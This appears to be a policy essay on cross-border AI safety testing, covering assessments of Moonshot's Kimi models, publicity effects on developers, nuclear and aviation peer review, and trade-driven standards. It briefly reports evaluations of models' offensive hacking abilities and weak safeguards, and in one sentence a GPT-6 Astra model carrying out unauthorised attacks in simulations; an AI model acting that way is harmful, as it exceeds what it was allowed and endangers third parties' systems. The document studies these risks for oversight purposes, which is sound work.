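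Independent researchers evaluated the safety of the next version, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in early 2026 without a safety evaluation. They tested it for risks including help with weapons and hacking, sabotage, and censorship. Its knowledge of dangerous subjects was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was competent at hacking but worse than frontier models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities on its own. The researchers called their findings preliminary, but a developer could act on them more easily than on CAISI's scores because they identified the kinds of request that the model should have refused.

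### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability in the meantime and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

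The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. The model earns credit for progress, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

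The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that the steps run from reconnaissance, through stolen passwords, to data theft, and that the later ones are longer and need more specialist knowledge.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Strongest US models |
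|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

All of Kimi K3's credit on ExploitBench therefore came from intermediate steps. It did complete the network attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models had managed it six or seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so a real company might have stopped it. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

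Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out offensive operations during the tests. This finding is the most relevant to safety practice, but it takes up only two sentences of the assessment. The assessment includes no refusal rate and no comparison with the American models, because the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

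Readers could take the capability results as reassuring or alarming. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models, but those models were improving so fast that Uren described it as about level with the best models of six months earlier. UK AISI had estimated in July that other leading open-weight models trailed the closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it estimated for most of 2025.

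### What Moonshot did next

Moonshot published the weights anyway. TechInformed reports that the model's custom licence sets conditions for companies that sell access to it and specifies how large products must display the Kimi name. These terms protect Moonshot's business but do little to stop hackers. Four days was too short to retrain the model, but Moonshot could have delayed the release in response to the assessment and did not.

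In late October Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. Concordia AI covered the change in its October 29 newsletter, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting vulnerabilities during training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error. For the open-weight release, it removed both from training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

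Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which requires a model to exploit recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Constantin adds that the original Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2), and the released model was still much better at hacking than the one that had alarmed officials in July.

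This was acceptable by Moonshot's own standard. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit is relative and has the same weakness as DeepSeek's. According to Constantin, Moonshot put a rival open model from DeepSeek at 85.7 per cent on the same test.

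The British and American assessment may have prompted the change, since three months is long enough to change a training run. But Maier mentions no reference to the assessment in Moonshot's announcement and describes the decision as the result of the company's own measurements. This is weak evidence against the testers' influence, because a Chinese company has little to gain from thanking the US government. The kind of change is more informative. The assessment had criticized K3's safeguards for not blocking hacking. If Moonshot was responding to that criticism, it did so by removing training data, which is a sensible choice for open weights because users can strip out refusals.

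China's government may have had more influence. Baptista reports that about a week before the announcement, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft was published too late to affect training, but officials had been discussing export limits since July, and a company in Beijing might well have known what rules to expect. The change also seems to have done Moonshot little harm. By the company's own figures, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

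TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were public by November 5, which allowed a proper retest. On December 8, Britain's AISI published the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones, Moonshot's model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had performed that well before.

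The retest broadly supports Moonshot's claim that it had not advanced the frontier, because Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model. But it also shows that anyone could now download hacking ability that had been at the closed-model frontier in June, so the claim offers little comfort. The cuts may not last either. In October UK AISI found that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight biology models was effective, but that further training could undo it, and the same might be true of hacking.

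The clearest improvement was in disclosure. Few developers publish comparisons of the same model with and without a safety measure to show what the measure achieved, and Maier suggests asking others to do so. A foreign institute could ask this of any developer without revealing anything about its own tests.

### Shame, information and implied threat

A published test can change a developer's conduct by embarrassing the company in front of customers and other researchers, by giving the company or its customers new information, or by making the company fear what the tester's government will do next. Only the fear of punishment makes publishing coercive, and the tester may not intend to cause that fear.

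Even if someone proved that Moonshot changed its training because of the assessment, it would still be unclear whether the company was embarrassed, better informed or frightened. The US government had accused it of copying an Anthropic model and using banned Nvidia chips. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) dates the accusation to July 22, the day before the assessment came out. The Treasury secretary was threatening sanctions in the same month.

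The embarrassment may even have encouraged more dangerous models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the gap between the model's score of 32.2 per cent and the American average of 76.2. The obvious way for a company to look better next time is to build a model that is better at cyberattacks. Capability scores rank developers against each other even when the testers mean them as a warning. Institutes that want safer conduct should put safeguard results first, since a developer can improve those only by protecting the model.

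Comparing cases would help show why developers respond to tests. If tests change conduct by informing developers, a private report should work nearly as well as a public one. If shame matters, developers should respond more when a public report names them. If the threat of sanctions matters, a French or Korean developer, which has much less to fear from Washington, should react less than a Chinese one to the same finding. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for AI.

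### What ratings of countries have achieved

The evidence on governments is better. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which has sorted countries into tiers since 2001. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them. Countries on its "watch list", just above the lowest tier, were also more likely to do so. Kelley and Simmons argue that ratings exert social pressure because officials dislike seeing their country ranked beside states they look down on.

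This is encouraging for anyone who publishes tests of foreign models, since a rival government can apparently change policy abroad by grading countries. But the trafficking report also carries the threat that countries in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, though presidents have often waived the penalty. The State Department also did not pick countries at random, so some may have been about to act anyway. And the study measured whether countries passed a law, which is much easier than reducing trafficking. The equivalent for an AI company would be publishing a safety framework, and many of those frameworks have changed little.

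NTI's Nuclear Security Index is a closer match, because its publisher is a charity with no power to punish anyone. Since 2012 it has scored countries on how well they protect materials that can be used in nuclear weapons. NTI lets governments check the data before publication, which gives officials a reason to talk to NTI and shows them what would raise their score. Between the first edition in 2012 and the second in 2014, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of these materials fell from 32 to 25.

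NTI can't take credit for much of that fall, because world leaders were holding summits on nuclear security from 2010 to 2016 and the United States was paying to remove material from several countries. The index also relies mainly on published laws and treaty commitments, because NTI cannot inspect guards and fences. In 2023, after the summits had ended, NTI reported that security in countries with weapons-usable material was getting worse for the first time. So the index probably helped officials who already wanted to improve security, but could not replace the political attention the summits had brought.

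Governments that care about a rating may also pressure the people who produce it. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered the data for several countries, including China. An AI institute that depends on developers for early access to their models has a similar incentive to rate those models leniently.

### Answering the charge of propaganda

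A Chinese developer can dismiss an American test as part of the contest between the two countries, and American officials have made this easy. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to declare that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measures of censorship and downloads also make the evaluation look like part of that contest, because they matter more to national rivalry than to catastrophic risk.

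The reception of Kimi K3 followed the same pattern. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained that discussion from Beijing to Washington concentrated on who was winning the AI race. The *South China Morning Post* filed Shen's article under "Tech War". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* used the scores to support the theft allegation. It argued that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would be good at general tasks and weak at hacking, as Kimi K3 was. The inference is plausible but far from proof. Developers have less reason to help with future safety tests when earlier results are used as evidence against them.

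Testing one's own country's models in the same way is probably the best reply. UK AISI has a good record here, given that Britain is a close American ally. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Kimi K3 assessment was less even-handed. It named the Chinese models but gave only an average for the leading American ones, and it tested no model's safeguards except Kimi K3's. Testing every model both as the public gets it and with its safeguards off would have shown whether the American products also helped an attacker.

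Open methods help too. Moonshot can rerun ExploitBench and dispute its score, but it has to trust the institutes about any test they keep private. Some secrecy is unavoidable, so a reasonable compromise is for the institutes to publish the scoring rules and a few harmless examples, and let a third party check the rest.

That third party could also do the testing. The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 was not published in any government's name, and the unflattering shutdown result for DeepSeek's V4 Pro came from Concordia, a Chinese organisation that DeepSeek had hired. DeepSeek could have ignored the same finding much more easily if it had come from CAISI. However, independent testers often lack a state institute's computing power and secret test material, and those paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient.

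### CAICT's anonymous results

Chinese developers can't dismiss tests by the state-backed CAICT as foreign propaganda. In July 2025, CAICT released an assessment of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Western testers reached similar conclusions on this point.

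CAICT named the companies but mostly did not say which model got which result, so customers can't avoid the two high-risk models and their developers suffer no public embarrassment. CAICT also found that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to lead it astray. In a separate test of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), all 15 models had a rate above 10 per cent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

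Anonymity helps CAICT and its partner industry alliance recruit companies, since fewer would volunteer if they expected bad publicity. CAICT can still inform developers by giving each its own scores, and its link to the industry ministry puts some pressure on them. But outsiders cannot check whether a high-risk model improved. CAICT also promised to publish results from its 2026 tests. Its certificates reward the developers that pass and leave the others unnamed, which is gentler publicity than CAISI's.

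### Testing together

Joint authorship makes a result harder to attribute to one country's interests, but how much harder depends on which countries are involved. Britain and the United States are close allies, so a reader in Beijing may assume their two institutes represent the same interests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers a wider choice. It started in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its current name a year later. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, although several Chinese institutions formed an association in 2025 to represent the country in this kind of work.

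The network's joint exercises have mostly evaluated testing methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same benchmarks on a Meta model to see why their scores differed. In 2025 Singapore led a second exercise, which tested one Mistral model and one Google model in ten languages, including Mandarin, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards varied between languages. The AI models that graded the answers were also more reliable in some languages than in others, so people have to check the grades. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. According to UK AISI, its subjects were leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

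Joint testing exercises make later results more credible, though they don't put pressure on a particular developer. If institutes in Seoul, Nairobi and Paris get the same score with the same method, a developer can't easily blame the tester. The exercises also give smaller countries practice in testing the models their companies and citizens use, wherever those models were developed.

The network met again in Seoul in 2026 to work on best practice and open questions in evaluation. UK AISI published its account of the meeting on July 23, the same day as the Kimi K3 assessment. Only two network members had signed that assessment. Singapore or South Korea would have been a useful third participant in the retest, since both have institutes that could run it and neither country was accusing Moonshot of theft.

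## Peer review and training among operators: nuclear power and civil aviation

Published tests show a developer's weaknesses to its customers and competitors. Nuclear operators and airlines have also used a more private method, in which people who run the same kind of equipment visit each other, point out faults in confidence and help fix them. AI developers barely do this. Chinese companies took part in both industries, so their record is a useful guide to what the method might achieve.

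### China's unexpected safety record

Jeffrey Ding, who also studied transfers of nuclear weapon safety technology, says China often leads the world on safety measures in nuclear power and civil aviation. He made the claim in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) even pointed to China as a model when it was helping India. Ding treats this as a puzzle because scholars usually expect dangerous technology to be safest in democracies, where journalists and campaigners can expose companies that hide violations. China is authoritarian and was still poor when it began building reactors and buying Western jets.

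One of Ding's early hypotheses is that international industry associations did much to improve safety in nuclear power and civil aviation. A crash can put passengers off other airlines too, so well-run companies have a selfish reason to help badly run ones. The associations keep their findings private because operators with poor results are more willing to compare themselves with others if the public can't see the comparison. Ding thinks that private shaming has worked better than public shaming in these industries, but the secrecy also makes private shaming hard for him to study.

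### A nuclear peer review from invitation to follow-up

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 damaged confidence in reactors everywhere, including those of different designs. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy closed all its plants. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to WANO, its first peer review took place in 1992 at Paks, a Soviet-designed plant in Hungary. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO has completed more than 1,000.

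Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described the peer review process in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. Once the plant confirms a date, WANO assembles a team of up to 25 experienced people from other operators, some of them foreign. The team leader must have reached the level of plant manager. About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, performance figures and analyses of past events, and the leader makes a preliminary visit.

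The team then spends at least ten working days on site. Reviewers watch people work, read records, interview staff and compare notes every day. If one reviewer sees a technician skip a line in a checklist and another finds an outdated procedure in a workshop, neither finding matters much alone, but together they may point to a wider problem with how the plant uses procedures. The team writes this up as an "area for improvement", with the facts, possible consequences and likely causes. It checks the facts with the plant's managers and presents the main problems to the company's chief executive.

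Only the company and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Kovynev explains that workers would tell the reviewers less if the report became public. WANO then offers workshops and visits from specialists, and a smaller team usually returns after two years to see what the plant has fixed. WANO now aims to review every plant every four years. Since 2014 each plant has also received a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

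WANO's reviewers can't fine a plant or shut it down, but membership requires operators to host them. Every commercial nuclear operator in the world is a member, so a company that refused would stand out among its peers.

### What International Atomic Energy Agency missions add

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has run a similar service since 1982. Its Operational Safety Review Teams visit a plant at the government's request and compare it with the agency's published safety standards. The results often become public, which informs outsiders but makes the reviewers more cautious about what they write. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) observes that the IAEA's reports are often quite diplomatic, and that WANO can be more candid because it keeps its reports confidential.

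Secrecy puts newcomers at a disadvantage. WANO (2025) notes that companies building their first reactor may not yet be members, so they can't use its database of review results. The IAEA shares the results of its derestricted missions with anyone in the industry who asks, but new operators may not know to ask.

The IAEA also reviews regulators, and officials from rival countries take part. The *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2010) lists a Chinese reviewer, Liu Hua, on its team. A few months earlier, the agency had sent foreign experts to review China's regulator. A government probably finds it easier to accept criticism from a rival's officials when its own officials also serve as reviewers.

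### Evidence that the reviews change anything

The IAEA examined 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018, usually held 18 months after the first visit, and found that plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of the findings. This is good evidence that plants act on the advice, and few AI safety programmes have anything comparable. But plants that invite a team back have probably worked on the findings, and "satisfactory progress" can include findings that still need a lot of work. The figure also doesn't show how many of the problems the plants would have fixed anyway, or whether accidents became less likely.

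Evidence about WANO's effect is weaker. Its former chief executive, Peter Prozesky, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2019 that since WANO began, the industry had greatly improved on measures such as automatic shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. He said WANO couldn't take the credit, though it had helped by "holding up the mirror". Regulators and owners were also pushing for improvement, and because nearly every plant joined WANO, there are hardly any non-members to compare with.

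Wahlström and colleagues thought WANO's reviews were very good at identifying and correcting organisational weaknesses. But they based this judgement on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff, and did not compare reviewed plants with others. They also found that many people at host plants saw the review as just another burden.

### Reactors in China and the former Soviet Union

China had 60 reactors in commercial operation in April 2026, according to Zheng (2026), and its regulator reports no event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale. Serious accidents are so rare that this record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Since 1979, three accidents have melted a power reactor's core, counting Fukushima as one, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. China's reactors account for roughly 700 of those reactor-years. At the world average rate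 they would have had about 0.1 such accidents, so a fleet with an average safety level would probably have had none.

Performance ratings are more informative. Zheng (2025), in *Role in global nuclear power continues to grow*, reports that China had 43 per cent of the world's highest-rated reactors but only about 13 per cent of all reactors. This may be partly because its reactors are newer than most. A high rating also doesn't directly measure the chance of an accident.

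Foreign operators trained China's nuclear workforce long before the first WANO review. Beijing Review's *Worth Their Weight in Gold* reports that China sent 115 young professionals to France and Britain for a year to learn how to design, build and run plants, at a cost of about $260,000 per person. The French utility EDF had as many as 100 experts at the Daya Bay plant during construction, later sent several dozen engineers to the neighbouring Ling Ao plant, and still has a maintenance adviser at Daya Bay. WANO's visits therefore reached people who already knew how a well-run plant worked. A developer without such training might get much less out of a two-week review.

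The Soviet-designed reactors started from a worse position. WANO reported considerable improvements in industrial safety, maintenance and the condition of equipment at the South Ukraine plant after its first review in 1995. But WANO was reporting on its own success, and Western governments were also paying for safety upgrades in the region. The European Union made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agree to close their riskiest Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining. Peer review was therefore one of several causes of improved safety, and for the reactors covered by those agreements the decisive cause was coercion, or something close to it.

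Ukraine also shows how peer review can survive a conflict. Its plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre from the start. In 2017 the Moscow and Paris centres jointly reviewed the Rivne plant, which World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* calls the first review of this kind. The Ukrainian operator later arranged for the Paris centre to take over its reviews. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reports that WANO's board moved all of Ukraine's plants to the Paris centre on March 31, 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Because WANO has several centres, the plants could keep their reviews without depending on an office in an enemy's capital, which a direct arrangement between two companies can't offer.

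### Chinese aviation before and after the reforms

Chinese airlines were dangerous in the early 1990s. In early 1993 the head of the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the national regulator, admitted that recent crashes had exposed hidden dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* quotes a Chinese newspaper's explanation that airlines had let pilots fly overtime to cope with a 30 per cent rise in passengers in one year.

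Dividing passengers by deaths gives a rough measure of what happened next. The table covers fatal crashes of jets belonging to mainland Chinese airlines.

| Period | Fatal crashes | Deaths on board | Passengers carried | Passengers per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–94 | 6 | about 480 | 103 million | about 215,000 |
| 1995–2004 | 5 | about 390 | 720 million | about 1.8 million |
| 2005–14 | 1 | 44 | 2.5 billion | about 58 million |
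| 2015–24 | 1 | 132 | 5.2 billion | about 39 million |

Single crashes greatly affect the last two rows. But even if another jet crash had killed 150 people in 2005–14, flying would still have been about 60 times safer than in 1992–94.

Flying became safer worldwide in those years. William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation calculated that the world would have had 30 major accidents in 2006 at the 1996 rate, instead of 11 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007). Oster, Strong and Zorn cite a 42 per cent improvement in the global accident rate between 2000 and about 2010. China's improvement was much larger than either, so the worldwide trend explains only part of it.

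Better aircraft explain another part of the improvement. China retired its Soviet-designed airliners, including the type of Tupolev that crashed near Xi'an in June 1994, killing 160 people. But four of the six jets that crashed in 1992–94 were Western models. In one of those crashes, at Urumqi in 1993, the pilots lacked proper training to fly their modern aircraft and did not understand an English warning to pull up.

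### Boeing's help and the FAA's threat

About a week after the Xi'an crash, Boeing began offering free safety courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff, and free simulator time to pilots. Boeing and later the FAA also helped China rewrite its aviation rules, according to a 2007 *Wall Street Journal* report that Wenxuecity reposted. The Marron Institute explains that Boeing and Airbus expected unsafe airlines to hurt their sales eventually, while the FAA wanted Chinese aircraft flying to the United States to be safe. They gave their advice cautiously to avoid offending Chinese officials.

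China did much of the work itself. According to the aviation journalist Paul Lewis, the CAAC paid for and directed a fourfold expansion of pilot training over four years in the 1990s. The regulator also had to get people to report mistakes. American pilots report them partly because the rules protect those who do, but Chinese staff were afraid of punishment. Ding's interviews suggest that China solved this by punishing people more heavily for failing to report. Although the foreign help was voluntary, Chinese airlines had to comply with the CAAC.

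The FAA was also prepared to use coercion. Since 1992 it has assessed whether foreign regulators meet international standards, and in September 1994 it began to publish the results. When a regulator fails, its country's airlines, however well run, can't add flights to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report, Chinese officials knew these assessments were coming. China kept its top rating, so it avoided these restrictions, but the threat may have made the free courses more attractive.

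India lost its top rating in January 2014, recruited more inspectors and regained the rating in April 2015. Thailand lost the same rating in December 2015 and took more than nine years to regain it. A downgrade gives a government a strong reason to act but doesn't supply trained inspectors. Both cases show that the regulators eventually met the standard, but not that fewer aircraft crashed.

FlightGlobal reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation body, gained the power in 1998 to audit every member country's aviation authority. ICAO gives the country the report and later returns to check whether it has followed the recommendations. If it hasn't, ICAO can publish the report, so governments have a chance to fix problems before they face public embarrassment.

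The Chinese record can't show whether help would have worked without the threat. It does suggest that the threat alone would not have been enough, because the pilots at Urumqi needed training. Slower growth probably helped as well, since passenger numbers rose by only 1 per cent in 1997, which gave the airlines time to catch up. But safety kept improving even as traffic more than doubled between 1997 and 2004 and doubled again by 2010.

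### The conditions that made it work

In both industries, an accident at one company hurts the others. Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers across borders, so a French utility loses nothing by helping a Chinese plant improve. Airlines do compete, but Boeing wanted all the airlines that bought its planes to be safe.

Confidentiality let people admit faults, but it didn't solve every problem of trust. Prozesky said that national policies had sometimes kept WANO staff from joining review teams, and that members were unwilling to share information about physical security. WANO therefore leaves security out of its reviews.

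Advice was also easier to use because operators in different countries had similar equipment. A Boeing instructor could teach the same procedures in Seattle and Guangzhou, and many of China's early reactors were based on French designs that EDF knew well.

Peer review also needed a domestic authority that could force operators to act. The American operators' association, on whose reviews WANO modelled its own, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company was able to ignore it until 1987, when the US regulator found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

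### Designing a peer review for two AI developers

If an American developer and a Chinese developer of open-weight models agreed to review each other, a good subject would be how each decided to release its last major model, because a released model contains fewer secrets than the next one.

The team could have eight members: three engineers from the visiting company, three from developers in countries such as South Korea and France, and two permanent staff from a neutral secretariat, perhaps in Singapore. One of the engineers from the third countries should lead it. The host would send documents four weeks ahead, because WANO's six months is too long for companies that release several models a year. The visit would last five days, and the two companies would swap roles within two months so that neither could collect information and then withdraw.

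| Subject | What reviewers see | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Plans, dates, scores and logs of harmless tests | Hazardous questions, working attacks, unreleased models |
| Safeguards | Results with and without them, and how staff handle alarms | Filter instructions and alarm thresholds |
| Release decision | Who could object, who did and what changed | Business plans and customers' names |
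| Incident handling | Summaries of past incidents and a live drill | Users' data and unrepaired vulnerabilities |
| The model | Supervised use of the released version | Training data, training methods and computer security |

The drill would probably be the most useful part. On the second morning, the secretariat would give an engineer a made-up test result showing that a model due for release the next day can break into well-defended networks. The reviewers would watch whom the engineer calls, how long the news takes to reach someone with authority, and whether that person can stop the release. The drill would fill some of the gaps that outside tests left in the DeepSeek baseline.

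The team would then agree on the facts with the host and present perhaps five areas for improvement to its chief executive. For example, it might find that the safety team learned the launch date too late to finish its tests. Two members would return at the next major release to see what had changed. The secretariat would announce only that the review had taken place. Once six companies had joined, it could also publish the share of findings they had resolved, as the IAEA does, without revealing which company had done badly.

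Both governments would have to allow a peer review visit. US nuclear export rules offer a precedent (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). An American company may give operational safety help to certain foreign civilian reactors if it notifies the Energy Department and receives written approval within 45 days. A similar rule for AI could approve a list of safety subjects in advance. Without such a rule, a company's lawyers might well advise against the visit, since the June 2026 order to Anthropic treated foreigners' access to a model as an export.

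### The conditions that AI lacks

Common equipment is the easiest condition to meet. Developers build similar models and use many of the same public tests, so engineers from rival companies would understand each other's problems.

AI developers mostly lack a shared reputation. Ding points out that AI has had no accident comparable to Chernobyl to push companies to cooperate. AI developers also compete for the same customers worldwide, and if Moonshot had a serious accident, some of its customers would move to another company. An American developer that helped Moonshot would be making a competitor more trustworthy, which it would do only if it feared that an accident there would hurt the whole industry.

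Confidentiality would be hard to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers, says that companies need clearer frameworks and protections before they can share safety information responsibly. A Chinese developer hosting a review would also be foolish to speak openly if American officials could demand the reviewers' notes.

Neither country has an AI regulator like the CAAC or the FAA, whose inspectors have decades of experience in judging whether an operator is safe. China's internet regulator vets AI services before they open to the public, but it has focused on content. A developer could accept all five findings without acting on any of them.

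### How close AI had come by late 2026

AI companies cite these industries as models. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, named the IAEA and global aviation safety rules as examples for a body to oversee AI laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member. Both proposals were for government oversight, and neither would require engineers from rival companies to visit each other.

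The arrangements that AI companies have made public contain some elements of peer review among operators. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but both companies are American, and neither examined how the other made decisions. METR's access to American developers and Concordia's work for DeepSeek were also each within a single country. UK AISI works across a border, but it is a government body. Companies in rival countries could also be reviewing each other without outsiders knowing.

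Outside auditing may arrive sooner than peer review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage (2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to non-public information so they can check developers' claims about safety and security. This would help customers and governments decide which developers to trust, whereas peer review helps a company find its own faults. Combining the two would be a mistake, because engineers have a reason to hide problems if they expect outsiders to judge their company on the results.

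Starting with a pair of rivals would also be difficult. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates could review each other first, starting from their published safety frameworks, and invite a Chinese engineer to join the team, as the IAEA did when it reviewed the American nuclear regulator. The engineer's company would see how a review works before deciding whether to host one.

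## Getting safety standards adopted through trade

A developer can accept a peer reviewer's advice and then ignore it, and few AI regulators could make it act. Customers may give it a better reason to follow the advice. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following rules, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Such companies may well test their models more carefully if foreign customers or laws require it.

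### How a standard crosses a border

The most direct route is a market-access rule. A country sets conditions for selling there, and foreign companies that want to sell to its customers meet those conditions. They may then follow the same rule elsewhere, which is known as the Brussels effect.

Buyers can also write a standard into their contracts. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and this affected factories in countries with weak environmental laws. Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that companies adopted ISO 14001 more often where their country's main export markets had already adopted it. AI buyers could do the same. The German company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products, according to the Chinese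 business site 虎嗅网's article *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Siemens could ask for the results of hacking and refusal tests with every new version, which would give Alibaba a commercial reason to run them.

Voluntary certification saves buyers from having to inspect each supplier themselves. The main AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023. To get it, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier checks this, usually every year. The *AI Governance Handbook* lists two companion standards from 2025, one on assessing the impact of AI systems and one on certifiers.

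ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages risk, but it doesn't require any tests for dangerous capabilities or limit what a model may do. A developer that followed its own procedure could hold the certificate and still publish the weights of a model that can break into company networks. Anthropic has had the certificate since January 2025, but a buyer who wants to know whether Claude helps hackers still has to look at test results. The certificate is more useful for ruling out suppliers that have no procedure.

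Finally, a foreign regulator may copy the rule. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the European Union's AI Act in singling out high-impact uses and very large models. But governments do not always follow the European example. Japan's 2025 law has no fines and relies mostly on cooperation.

### The developer's choice as a formula

Suppose one market adopts a strict safety rule and the others don't. Four amounts determine what a developer does:

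- *R* is its yearly profit in the strict market before the cost of complying.
- *S* is the cost of complying there.
- *E* is the extra cost of following the same rule everywhere else, including customers it loses.
- *D* is the cost of keeping two versions.

Compared with leaving the strict market, the developer gains *R − S − E* by offering everyone one strict version and *R − S − D* by keeping two versions. It follows the rule everywhere if *E* < *D* and *S + E* < *R*, and keeps two versions if *D* < *E* and *S + D* < *R*. It leaves the strict market if both options cost more than that market earns, that is, if *S* + min(*E*, *D*) > *R*.

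The table works this out with invented figures, in millions of euros a year.

| Developer and rule | *R* | *S* | *E* | *D* | Gain from one version | Gain from two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, tests before release | 400 | 30 | 5 | 60 | 365 | 310 | Strict rule everywhere |
| Large developer, filter that annoys users | 400 | 30 | 80 | 10 | 290 | 360 | Two versions |
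| Small developer, tests before release | 25 | 30 | 5 | 60 | −10 | −65 | Leave |

Trade is likely to spread evaluations and careful release decisions further than it spreads filters or incident reports. A developer that tests a model for its European customers has also tested it for everyone else, unless it trains a separate model for other markets. Filters and disclosure are easier to confine to one market. The developer can switch off a filter on its servers for users in other countries with little effort, and people in Brazil can't read a confidential report to a regulator in Brussels.

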